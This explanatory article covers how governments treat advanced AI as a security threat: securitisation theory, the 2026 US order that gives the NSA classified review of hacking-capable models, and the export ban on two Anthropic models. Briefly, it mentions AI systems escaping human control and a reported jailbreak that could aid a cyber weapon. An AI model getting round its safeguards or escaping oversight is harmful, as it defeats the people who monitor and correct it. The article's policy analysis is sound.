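# Governments treating advanced AI as a security threat: surveillance, covert action, legal limits and escalation

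## What it means to treat AI as a security threat

The securitisation of artificial intelligence is the process by which governments and other powerful actors come to treat AI as a threat to survival that justifies steps outside ordinary politics. These steps include keeping AI models' capabilities secret, monitoring the people and programs that use them, banning access, and planning covert action against a rival's projects. The US National Security Agency judges models against a classified threshold of cyber capability under an executive order of June 2026. China's leaders also treat AI as a matter of state security. Supporters point to cyberattacks, biological weapons and systems that may escape human control. Critics worry about surveillance, power that nobody can review, and growing hostility between states, and both sides may be right, sometimes about the same measure.

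A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as a web browser, with little human direction. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model, which is why governments worry about their theft. Compute means the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. Governments can track compute more easily than weights, because a large data centre is hard to hide, while a spy can steal weights without anyone noticing.

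### Where the idea comes from

Near the end of the Cold War, security scholars disagreed about what the word "security" should cover. Some wanted to keep it for military force, while others wanted to add poverty, migration and the environment. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Ole Wæver (1995) doubted two assumptions that the second group had accepted from the first: that threats exist before anyone talks about them, and that more security is always better.

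Wæver's alternative came from the philosophy of language. J. L. Austin had pointed out that people use some sentences to do things as well as describe them, as when they say "I do" at a wedding or name a ship. Wæver argued that "security" works the same way. An official who applies the word to some development claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it." The claim has force because a threat to the state's survival comes before every other question. If the state loses its independence, its plans for schools and pensions no longer matter. Wæver also saw that rulers could easily abuse this right, since they ultimately decide what it covers.

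Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea into a full theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the founding text of the Copenhagen School. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) summarises its parts. A securitising actor, usually someone with authority, declares that something, called the referent object, faces a threat to its survival. The referent object may be the state, an industry, a religious community or the climate. The actor asks an audience to accept both the claim and an exceptional measure, which bypasses the usual rules of disclosure, debate or review. An issue can therefore be outside politics, a normal subject of public argument, or above normal argument because people regard it as a matter of survival.

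The amount of harm an issue causes does not determine whether governments treat it as a security threat. Critical Legal Thinking notes that far more people die each year in traffic than in terrorist attacks. Yet since 2001 governments have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

In March 2020 Emmanuel Macron told the French that they were at war with Covid-19. Baele and Thomson's *Securitization Theory* treats the president in such speeches as the securitising actor, citizens as the audience, the virus as the threat, the nation and its people as the referent objects, and curfews and lockdowns as the exceptional measures. The speech itself was only an attempt, called a securitising move. A move succeeds if the audience accepts both the threat and the measures. Moves can fail, and even those that mostly succeed can meet resistance. During the pandemic,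 some politicians demanded closer parliamentary scrutiny of the rules, and Sweden held back from war language and relied more on individual responsibility.

With AI, the choice of referent object, the thing to be protected, matters a great deal. Some speakers want to protect the state and some want to protect humanity. Others want to protect a technical lead over a rival, in which case the exceptional measure may be to remove rules. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win an AI race. In 2025 the US Congress considered but did not enact a ten-year ban on state-level AI regulation, whose supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China. Abiri accepts that AI poses real security problems but thinks this remedy makes them worse, partly because leads do not last. The performance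 gap between American and Chinese systems had shrunk from nine to two percent in thirteen months. That is good evidence against a durable lead, but a weaker argument against someone who expects a decisive breakthrough soon and would value even a few months' head start.

### Who has to agree, and who does the work

The founders of securitisation theory said that an issue becomes securitised only when the audience accepts it, but they said much less about who the audience is or how a researcher could tell that it had accepted anything. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016) gather these criticisms in *'Securitization' revisited*, including Wæver's own admission that "audience" needs a better definition.

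Thierry Balzacq instead treats securitisation as an exchange between a speaker and listeners in a particular setting. That setting includes the immediate occasion, such as a summit or a hearing, and the wider background of institutions, culture and past events. A warning that persuades people in one decade can therefore sound absurd in another. A speaker often has more than one audience, and the most important is the "enabling audience", whose consent gives the speaker the power to act. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Tony Blair failed to win over the British public but won the vote in Parliament, which was enough for him to go ahead.

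This matters for AI because the enabling audience may be small. If a measure is based on classified findings, a handful of officials may be the only people able to accept or reject the case for it. Other measures need the consent of people who can judge from their own experience. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, gives the example of American officials who present Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat. European firms that have used the hardware without trouble may not be convinced, and Max leaves the outcome open.

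*Security Practices* (Balzacq, Basaran and colleagues, 2010), an essay Didier Bigo co-wrote, agrees with the Copenhagen School that people construct security problems, but objects that the school focuses too much on what politicians say. It studies the everyday work of police, border guards, intelligence services and the companies that supply them, such as building databases, identifying travellers and sharing files. Bigo calls these cooperating and competing agencies a field. Its members draw authority from the belief that they know more about danger than outsiders do, and they tend to handle each new problem with the tools they already have. This is how migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking ended up under a single security heading without anyone having to proclaim an emergency.

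The agencies also don't need emergency law, because routine, lawful measures can have exceptional effects. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka cite Tugba Basaran's work on airport waiting zones, where governments hold people under ordinary statutes.

Bigo's account is the better guide to surveillance. A head of government may announce a ban on an AI model in a speech, but monitoring consists of logs, identity checks, reports of unusual activity and rules about who sees them. In a *Foucault Studies* essay, Bigo describes how suspicion of particular categories of people produces "lists of persons of interest" that grow until they include nearly everyone. Such arrangements are also hard to undo. Balzacq and colleagues argue that when governments bring soldiers into domestic counter-terrorism, the deployment changes how police and military work together, and the old arrangement does not simply come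 back after the emergency. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of the United States, the European Union and China, finds the same gap in the theory as applied to AI. The theory explains how AI reached the security agenda but explains little about how institutions then act on the threat.

Bigo's approach allows routine office work to count as securitisation, which makes it hard to say what does not count. Baele and Thomson report the complaint that the word has become a catch-all. A sensible test is whether a routine removes something that people could previously see, contest or appeal against. A watch list that the people on it cannot inspect meets this test, but a safety inspection with published results does not.

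### How American institutions talk about AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to twenty-five American texts, or speech acts. They chose texts published through established channels by people or organisations with power or recognised expertise. To find government texts, they searched departments' websites for documents explicitly about AI and national security, technological risk or emerging threats, and they did not discard texts that went against their expectations. The technical texts included statements from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among scientists. They also included a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. The press texts came from CNN and *The New York Times*. The researchers then tagged passages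 with thirty codes, such as "risk" or "adversary", and counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together.

The government texts showed two patterns. Threat-based texts name an adversary, call for urgent action and justify secrecy or unconstrained action in the name of survival. Risk-based texts describe conditions that could lead to harm, usually without an enemy, and call for precautions, monitoring and regulation. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI is risk-based. "Risk" made up 42 percent of its codings and "regulation" 20 percent, compared with 1.6 percent for "militarization". The 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, was closer to the threat-based pattern. "Militarization" made up almost 11 percent of its codings and "regulation" about 3 percent, and the report mentioned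 China 696 times. Two texts used no security argument.

Most of the scientists' texts made humanity the referent object, meaning the thing to be protected, a pattern that Buzan and Wæver named macrosecuritisation. The best-known example is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, which placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Aschenbrenner's essay is an exception, as it is about protecting the "free world", led by the United States, against rivals such as China.

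Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think an institution's mandate explains much of the difference between the texts, since a defence body tends to see adversaries and a civilian department tends to see things to regulate. They also noticed that most of the threat-based documents came from Donald Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Joe Biden's. But they had too few Trump-era orders to draw a conclusion, and one of those, from 2020, did not fit the pattern.

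The counts need careful interpretation. Of the three documents, a 2020 Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security had the highest share of codings for "militarization", at almost 44 percent. A research report about military AI will use military words whether or not it recommends anything exceptional, so the measure reflects subject matter as well as alarm. The study also covers only moves, meaning what speakers said, and does not test whether any audience accepted them. The texts are from 2024 or earlier, before the measures of 2026. The distinction between threat and risk still holds well enough, because it is based on what each text recommends and the numbers only illustrate it.

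The consequences the two researchers describe mostly concern competition between states. A government that sees AI as a contest with a rival will want to militarise it and may take less care over safety. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up work on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. At the extreme, a state might strike a rival's data centres to stop it gaining a decisive advantage.

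The underlying problem is what the political scientist John Herz called the security dilemma in 1950. When one state takes a step to protect itself, other states cannot tell whether the step is defensive, so they respond in kind and everyone ends up less safe. This can happen even if no state wants a conflict. For example, a government might put its best AI laboratories under military guard purely to prevent theft, and a rival might reasonably wonder what the laboratories were building.

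National security measures can also help other countries, a possibility that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, researchers at the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, take seriously. If the US government makes AI companies guard their model weights against Chinese spies, it also keeps the weights from criminals and terrorists. States first gave up biological weapons for their own reasons and only later negotiated the convention that bans them. The effect depends on whether a government fears the technology's dangers, which other states share, or fears losing the race, which sets states against each other. The researchers favor managing AI through risk-based policy and, over time, ordinary politics. They concede that a risk-based approach can make insecurity feel permanent and lead people to police themselves.

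### If the danger is real

An official who warns that a new model could help a small group build a biological weapon is making a securitising move if they present the danger as a matter of survival and ask for exceptional powers on that ground. This is so even if the warning is true, just as shouting "fire" in a theatre is the same act whether or not the building is burning. The audience still urgently needs to know whether the danger is real.

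The same official could describe the same danger and ask only for ordinary legislation. The 2023 executive order required developers of models above a certain threshold to report on their training and their test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that regulators make comparable demands of drug companies and aircraft makers. Such requirements can stay within normal politics however serious the danger.

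The theory cannot establish whether a threat exists, because its founders built it to explain how people come to agree on threats, and agreement is poor evidence of the facts. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka give the example of George W. Bush, who persuaded a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein held weapons of mass destruction ready for use. The opposite mistake is to assume that anyone who speaks of security must be exaggerating. Ian Loader, a criminologist writing in a symposium on the ethics of securitisation, argues that much critical work on security does this, implying that a response was out of proportion without showing how large the danger was.

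*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), by a guest scientist at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, states the case for alarm strongly. It argues that a nation may suddenly be able to use capable machine intelligence on a massive scale for strategic advantage, and that present plans cannot preserve security if that happens. It compares AI with nuclear weapons, which led governments to expand their scientific and military programmes, adopt deterrence, and build a system of arms control and non-proliferation. The comparison is useful because it shows that exceptional treatment can produce restraint as well as weapons. But the paper grew out of dozens of conversations with national security leaders, which are better evidence of what such people fear than of what AI can do. Judging what AI can do requires capability tests and records of actual incidents, preferably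 ones that outsiders can check.

Experience with disease suggests that treating a problem as a security threat has both benefits and drawbacks. Baele and Thomson summarise Stefan Elbe's research on HIV/AIDS, which found that calling the epidemic a security threat raised awareness and released money. But it also favoured national responses over cooperation and moved the work towards military and intelligence bodies with the power to override patients' civil liberties. When Barack Obama made Ebola a national security priority in 2014, he sent the army to set up a command centre in Liberia, on the grounds that no organisation was better at logistics. That is a fair argument for using security institutions when they are good at the particular task.

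The political theorist Rita Floyd has tried to say when such treatment is morally permissible. Floyd, in *Symposium introduction*, adapts the rules of just war and sets five conditions for starting:

- There must be an objective threat to survival, or to something's essential character, and its probability must be high enough.
- The referent object must deserve protection, which for a political order means that it meets basic human needs and respects those of outsiders.
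- The actor must sincerely intend to protect that object.
- The expected good must outweigh the expected harm.
- Security treatment must have a better chance of success than less harmful alternatives.

Floyd also sets conditions on how the measures are carried out. They should address only the threat that justified them, do as little harm as possible, and respect certain human rights. When the threat has gone, the actor should say so publicly and end the measures at once. An actor that meets the conditions is permitted to treat an issue as a security threat but is not obliged to, unless ordinary politics has already failed to deal with the threat. In that case, Floyd thinks the actor has a duty to do so.

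Under these conditions, a population facing an engineered pandemic clearly qualifies for protection. A company's technical lead does not qualify in itself, so whoever invokes it has to show what human need it serves. A government that uses a secret list before trying published rules would have trouble meeting the requirement to compare alternatives.

The test is hard to apply. Loader observes that officials often deny they are securitising anything, so they can reject the conditions as irrelevant, and that urgency is itself part of their claim. He also notes that Floyd does not require the audience to find the measure legitimate. That omission is serious for AI because governments and companies hold much of the evidence. Even when an official sincerely and correctly believes that all five conditions hold, outsiders may have no way to tell. Outside review cannot prove that a threat is real,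 but it might expose a mistaken claim.

### Five questions to put to any case

The theory, its critics and Floyd's conditions can be boiled down to five practical questions.

1. Who declares the threat? A president, an intelligence agency and an AI company have different knowledge and different interests. Where there was no declaration, look for the office whose routine work put the measure in place.

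2. What do they say is in danger? It may be the public, the state, humanity or a lead over a competitor. Officials sometimes name one and protect another, and the scope of the measure usually gives this away.

3. What evidence do they show? A test that others can repeat counts for more than a classified assessment, and a documented incident for more than a scenario. Secret evidence may be sound, but then someone independent needs to have seen it.

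4. What power do they claim? This covers bans, access to data, secrecy, exemption from existing rules and the use of force, along with how long the power lasts and what would end it.

5. Who can review it? A court, a legislature, an inspector or the public may be able to examine the claim and reverse the measure. It makes a difference whether they can do so before the measure takes effect or only afterwards, and whether they see the same evidence as the people who ordered it.

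## The US spy agency that decides which models are dangerous

The National Security Agency (NSA) spies on foreign communications for the US government and helps protect its most sensitive networks. On 2 June 2026, President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the NSA's director the power to decide which AI models are so good at hacking that they need special handling before release.

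The order came after a scare over Mythos, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. In April a preview version found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic gave selected organisations the model first so that they could strengthen their defences. The flaws are better evidence of a threat than most security claims offer, because the software's makers can check and fix each one. But they are evidence only about hacking, which is also all that the NSA tests for under the order. The tests would not cover a model that could help someone design a biological virus but was poor at breaking into computers.

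### What the order allows

Section 3 of the order gave a group of officials 60 days to do two jobs. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, led the group.

The first job was to build a "classified benchmarking process" to test models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and to set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others, but does not need their agreement. The order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities", and officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

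The second job was to design a voluntary scheme with the companies. It has three parts:

1. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early so that they can improve the security of critical infrastructure.

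The 30 days run before partners get access, so the public may wait longer. News reports often describe the period as a wait before public release.

Designation does not by itself create any duty. Under a further clause, nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. But this clause limits only section 3, and the government has other powers. Lawyers at Wilson Sonsini, writing in WSGR Data Advisor, point out that a model with a covered designation would be a strong candidate for export controls. They add that the Biden administration's reporting rules for AI developers rested on the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents make demands of private industry. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models.

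A standard clause in the order also prevents it from creating rights that anyone can enforce in court. A developer that objects to a designation would therefore need another law to sue under.

Officials had considered a much tougher version. Tom's Hardware reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory. A later draft allowed 90 days for the review, but Trump abandoned it in May. He said he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The final text presents advanced AI as a source of "new national security considerations" and promises American "global AI dominance", so the government is trying to protect both its computer networks and its lead over other countries.

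### After the 60 days

The deadline was 1 August. Two days later, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and said officials would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the tests and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. The White House still declined to publish the framework, though OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

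Withholding an unclassified document needs a different justification from protecting a military secret, and the White House did not offer one.

*Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (The Blaze, 2026) repeats some details that were leaked to Axios. The review applies only to closed models, whose makers keep the weights private, and open models, which anyone can download, are exempt. Officials examine each model in a secure environment, and the company's own employees have limited use of it during the 30 days. These details are second-hand, and The Blaze, unlike Constantin, describes the framework itself as classified.

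If the exemption is real, it is hard to defend on security grounds alone. A company can withdraw a closed model or cut off a customer who misuses it, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The reason may be practical, since Chinese companies make many of the most popular open models and are very unlikely to submit them to an American spy agency, but that would not explain exempting American models.

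In September the framework was still secret. CBS News noted that neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results of a review, or even say that one had taken place. The public learned from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company had submitted its Astra model. He mentioned it to Axios and called the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. Tim Harper of the group said the public had a right to know how the government was interpreting the law.

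*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes two months of informal arrangements without published criteria, which gave early signs, before August, of how the scheme worked in practice. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to a restricted group for two weeks. Roughly 100 organisations had approved access to frontier models, but nobody published the rules for joining them. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the government's main civilian testing centre to stop publishing its assessments of models. If the report is accurate, this is the clearest loss in the episode, because outsiders had been able to read and criticise those assessments.

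### Intelligence officials take the lead

The US testing centre was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute the same year. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the new names as part of the securitisation of frontier AI. It also notes that people now routinely call models "capabilities", as if they were weapons, and that independent testers have moved closer to national security agencies.

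The June order is stronger evidence than a new name because it changed who decides which models are dangerous. The American centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian body that normally develops technical standards in public. Under the order, the NSA makes the final decision, and the Commerce Department, acting through the institute, is one of the parties to be consulted. Wilson Sonsini's lawyers expect the process to run as a classified intelligence function.

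In the same month, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a rare joint warning. They said frontier models would fundamentally transform offensive hacking within months and told leaders to "act now", according to The American Conservative's *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI*. The agencies claimed no new powers. They urged companies to use AI to defend their systems, which is ordinary advice despite the urgent wording. The *Financial Times* objected that the agencies had in effect described an arms race between attackers and targets without explaining what governments were doing to make their countries safer.

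The vocabulary changed again on 29 September, when Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". *What's In A Name* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the new term has the same legal meaning for now, so it covers simple prediction software as well as frontier models. The order places no duty on private companies and contains no penalties, although on 8 October Trump posted that the White House regarded people who used the old term as "THE ENEMY". The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition. If Congress adopted it, existing AI laws might cover different products.

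On the same day, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary promises. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of checks. Each company monitors its models, including for attempts to break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee receives the reports. There is no common auditor or test method.

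On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI policy, and put Jay Clayton in charge. Clayton is the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US spy agencies. The other leaders, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

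Hindustan Times lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth among the members, with former AI adviser David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants. Under the charter, the group has 120 days to report on AI's risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. It must also consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards.

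The 120-day period began when the members adopted the charter on 15 October, so the report is due in mid-February 2027. At that first meeting they commissioned the president's science advisers to study AI risk but did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and hacks.

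Clayton believes that moving fast protects a country, because one that falls behind faces more danger from its adversaries. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*. He expects oversight to develop through discussion, as it did in finance, where regulators worked out risk models together with the banks. One weakness of the comparison is that the Force, unlike financial regulators, has no enforcement power. Two Democrats in Congress raised similar complaints. Lori Trahan said the initiative lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress, and Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections.

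Intelligence agencies had wanted a bigger part in evaluating models, according to *Washington Post* reporting relayed by Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI*. An intelligence official now chairs the Force, which will advise on the government's role. But the Force's leaders also include the head of a consumer-protection agency, and its subjects include civil liberties.

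The Justice Department has since set up its own task force, announced on 5 November, to coordinate criminal and civil cases that involve AI and to serve as the department's contact with the Force. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes the founding memorandum, which requires that American leadership in AI "be safeguarded against compromise".

On 3 December, members of the Force met six companies and agreed on dates for some of the accord's promises. Each company is to have an internal safety team and an outside auditor by the end of December, and minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies will also aim to have their board committees review compliance by the January date. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor,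 but they have no similar way to check the NSA's reviews.

### Should the threshold be secret?

The main argument for a classified threshold is that attackers could learn from a public one what to look for. If the NSA published the hacking tasks that a model must complete to count as covered, a hostile intelligence service would learn which attacks the agency thinks AI can now carry out, and perhaps which American systems the agency worries about most. A developer could also train a model to score just below the threshold. The NSA also probably knows attack methods that civilian testers do not, and it can use them in a test only if the test stays secret.

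These are good reasons for hiding the test questions. They are weaker for hiding the kinds of ability that trigger a review, and they do not apply to the number of models reviewed or how long the reviews took.

Lawyers at Ropes & Gray warn that developers may not know in advance whether their models will meet the threshold. Wilson Sonsini's lawyers add that the order sets no deadline for an answer and that a company will have little chance of challenging a decision based on a classified record. This uncertainty could be expensive for a company planning a launch, even if every NSA decision was correct.

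The public also had no say in the secret criteria. American agencies usually have to publish a draft and invite comments before they issue an ordinary regulation, but Ropes & Gray point out that there will be no such step for these criteria. Comments can make a rule better as well as more legitimate. For example, an outside researcher might notice that a test missed models that are harmless alone but dangerous when connected to the right software tools.

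Companies may find it hard to refuse to join the voluntary scheme. Ropes & Gray expect that if most large companies take part, the rest will face pressure to do the same. RUSI goes further and warns of capture. Because no shared standard exists, each company negotiates with the government alone. A company that gives the government early access can gain contracts and a reputation as a trusted supplier, while one that has already clashed with the Pentagon has little room to refuse. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told *The Register* that the government's part in choosing trusted partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. No such use of the partner list is publicly known, but it would be hard to detect because neither the list nor its criteria have been published.

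A developer outside the United States would have to hand an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency, and its own government might consider that a security risk. RUSI also expects other countries to put more money into their own models or rely more on open ones, including Chinese ones. It mentions a new European package on technological sovereignty and a British plan for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Both appeared only days after the June order, and Europe had wanted more control over its technology for years, so they are weak evidence of the order's effect. The sudden ban on two Anthropic models probably did more to make the fears of foreign governments and companies concrete.

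RUSI thinks security agencies' interest in AI is partly justified, but it objects that a small group decides who may use a model, by standards that others cannot see. It also fears that attention to the most advanced models will distract from basic precautions such as proper login checks and protection against phishing.

De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release and proposes a less secretive way to do it. For decades, American export controls have used public thresholds, such as encryption key length or processor performance, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. De Mooy suggests that AI could have similar public thresholds. Companies would know from these whether they might face a review, and secret tests would decide the result.

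The comparison with encryption is imperfect because anyone can count the bits in a key, while a model's hacking ability depends on the task, the tools and the user's skill. The usual substitute is the amount of computation used in training, which a developer knows beforehand. Earlier American rules set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. De Mooy concedes that this measures risk badly, because better methods get more ability out of the same computation, and a little further training can change what a model does without crossing the threshold. But the threshold only has to tell companies when to expect a test, not identify which models are dangerous.

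De Mooy also proposes that a model be released by default when the review period ends, unless the government can name a legal power to stop it. Companies would get written reasons, with secret details removed, and could appeal to another authority. The public would get yearly figures on how many models officials had reviewed and with what results, and none of these measures would require the NSA to reveal a hacking technique.

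### The cryptography findings of December

A real case soon tested these arguments. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when".

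Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws* reported that the companies restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. The case for withholding the methods was strong, because publishing them at the start would have helped attackers while users of the affected systems moved to different ones. Everyone who relies on those systems has to move because the flaws are in the underlying mathematics, and no software company can quickly fix them while keeping the old cryptographic method. Both companies had expected their own move to take several years and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

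But the companies did publish the facts that other people needed. They said the weaknesses existed, posed no immediate threat to the public, and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. A bank can act on that information without knowing how the attack works. De Mooy recommends a similar division, with technical findings kept secret and their existence and consequences made public. The case supports classifying the NSA's test methods, but not concealing whether a review took place.

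Secrecy also caused confusion in the week before the statement. On 2 December the NSA warned that AI companies' discoveries posed a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. A day later the White House said the discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". Both statements could be true, since a serious danger may be some way off, but outsiders could not examine the findings and had to guess which official to believe. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets before the government and the companies coordinated their messages.

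The *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies appeared to confirm that they were continuing, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. If the report is right, two large companies felt able to refuse a request from the agency that judges their models, which suggests that some voluntary cooperation in this field really is voluntary. A small company might find it harder to refuse.

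In its statement, Anthropic justifies the research with a principle from cryptography, that systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. By that principle, the NSA's secret benchmark is harder to trust than a public one, because only people with security clearance can check it for mistakes, such as a task that a weak model can pass by luck.

### Europe's published powers

The European Union gives a comparable job to its AI Office, a civilian body within the European Commission. Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the office request information and documents from developers of general-purpose AI models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, require access to it and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose. RUSI considers this contrast close to the central issue, because the American threshold is classified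 while the European powers are public.

The European powers are also much stronger on paper. A developer may decline to show a model to the NSA under the June order, but it cannot lawfully ignore a valid demand from the AI Office. A government can therefore publish its rules and still be strict with companies, and it could make its review tougher than the American one without making it more secret.

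The European system has problems of its own. RUSI reports that companies are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator, so the NSA may see some models sooner by asking than the AI Office does by using its legal powers. The EU's Code of Practice, a set of guidelines for complying with the Act, also calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate access" but doesn't define it. The rules are public, though companies and evaluators can still argue about how much access is enough.

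## The order that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred all foreigners from using two of Anthropic's AI models. It acted under export-control law, which normally governs what American companies may send abroad. The ban lasted eighteen days, and Anthropic could comply only by switching the models off for Americans too.

Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They are the same underlying system, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards meant to block requests such as those for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed and went to a limited set of customers. US officials had helped test Fable 5 before its release. A person close to the company told Reuters that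 the government had also approved the launch, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

### From the letter to the withdrawal

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports a deadline of 90 minutes. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it shut both models down worldwide, while its older models stayed available.

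The letter mentioned a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but gave no details. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave a fuller explanation, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes. Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Sacks, the jailbreak could help someone make a working cyber weapon, and officials turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5.

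Anthropic disputed this the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic added that probably no company can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly every new release. Two days later more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the ban.

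Both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the administration was already fighting the company over military use of its models. Anthropic's claim about other models is the easier one to check, since outsiders can test those models. Rozenshtein also notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict models with similar hacking abilities. That weakens the argument that hacking ability alone justified the ban, although officials could answer that only Anthropic had refused to act on a warning.

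Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. Kessler would not confirm or deny this, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He said it was based on a risk evaluation, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's civilian testing centre, is responsible for assessing models.

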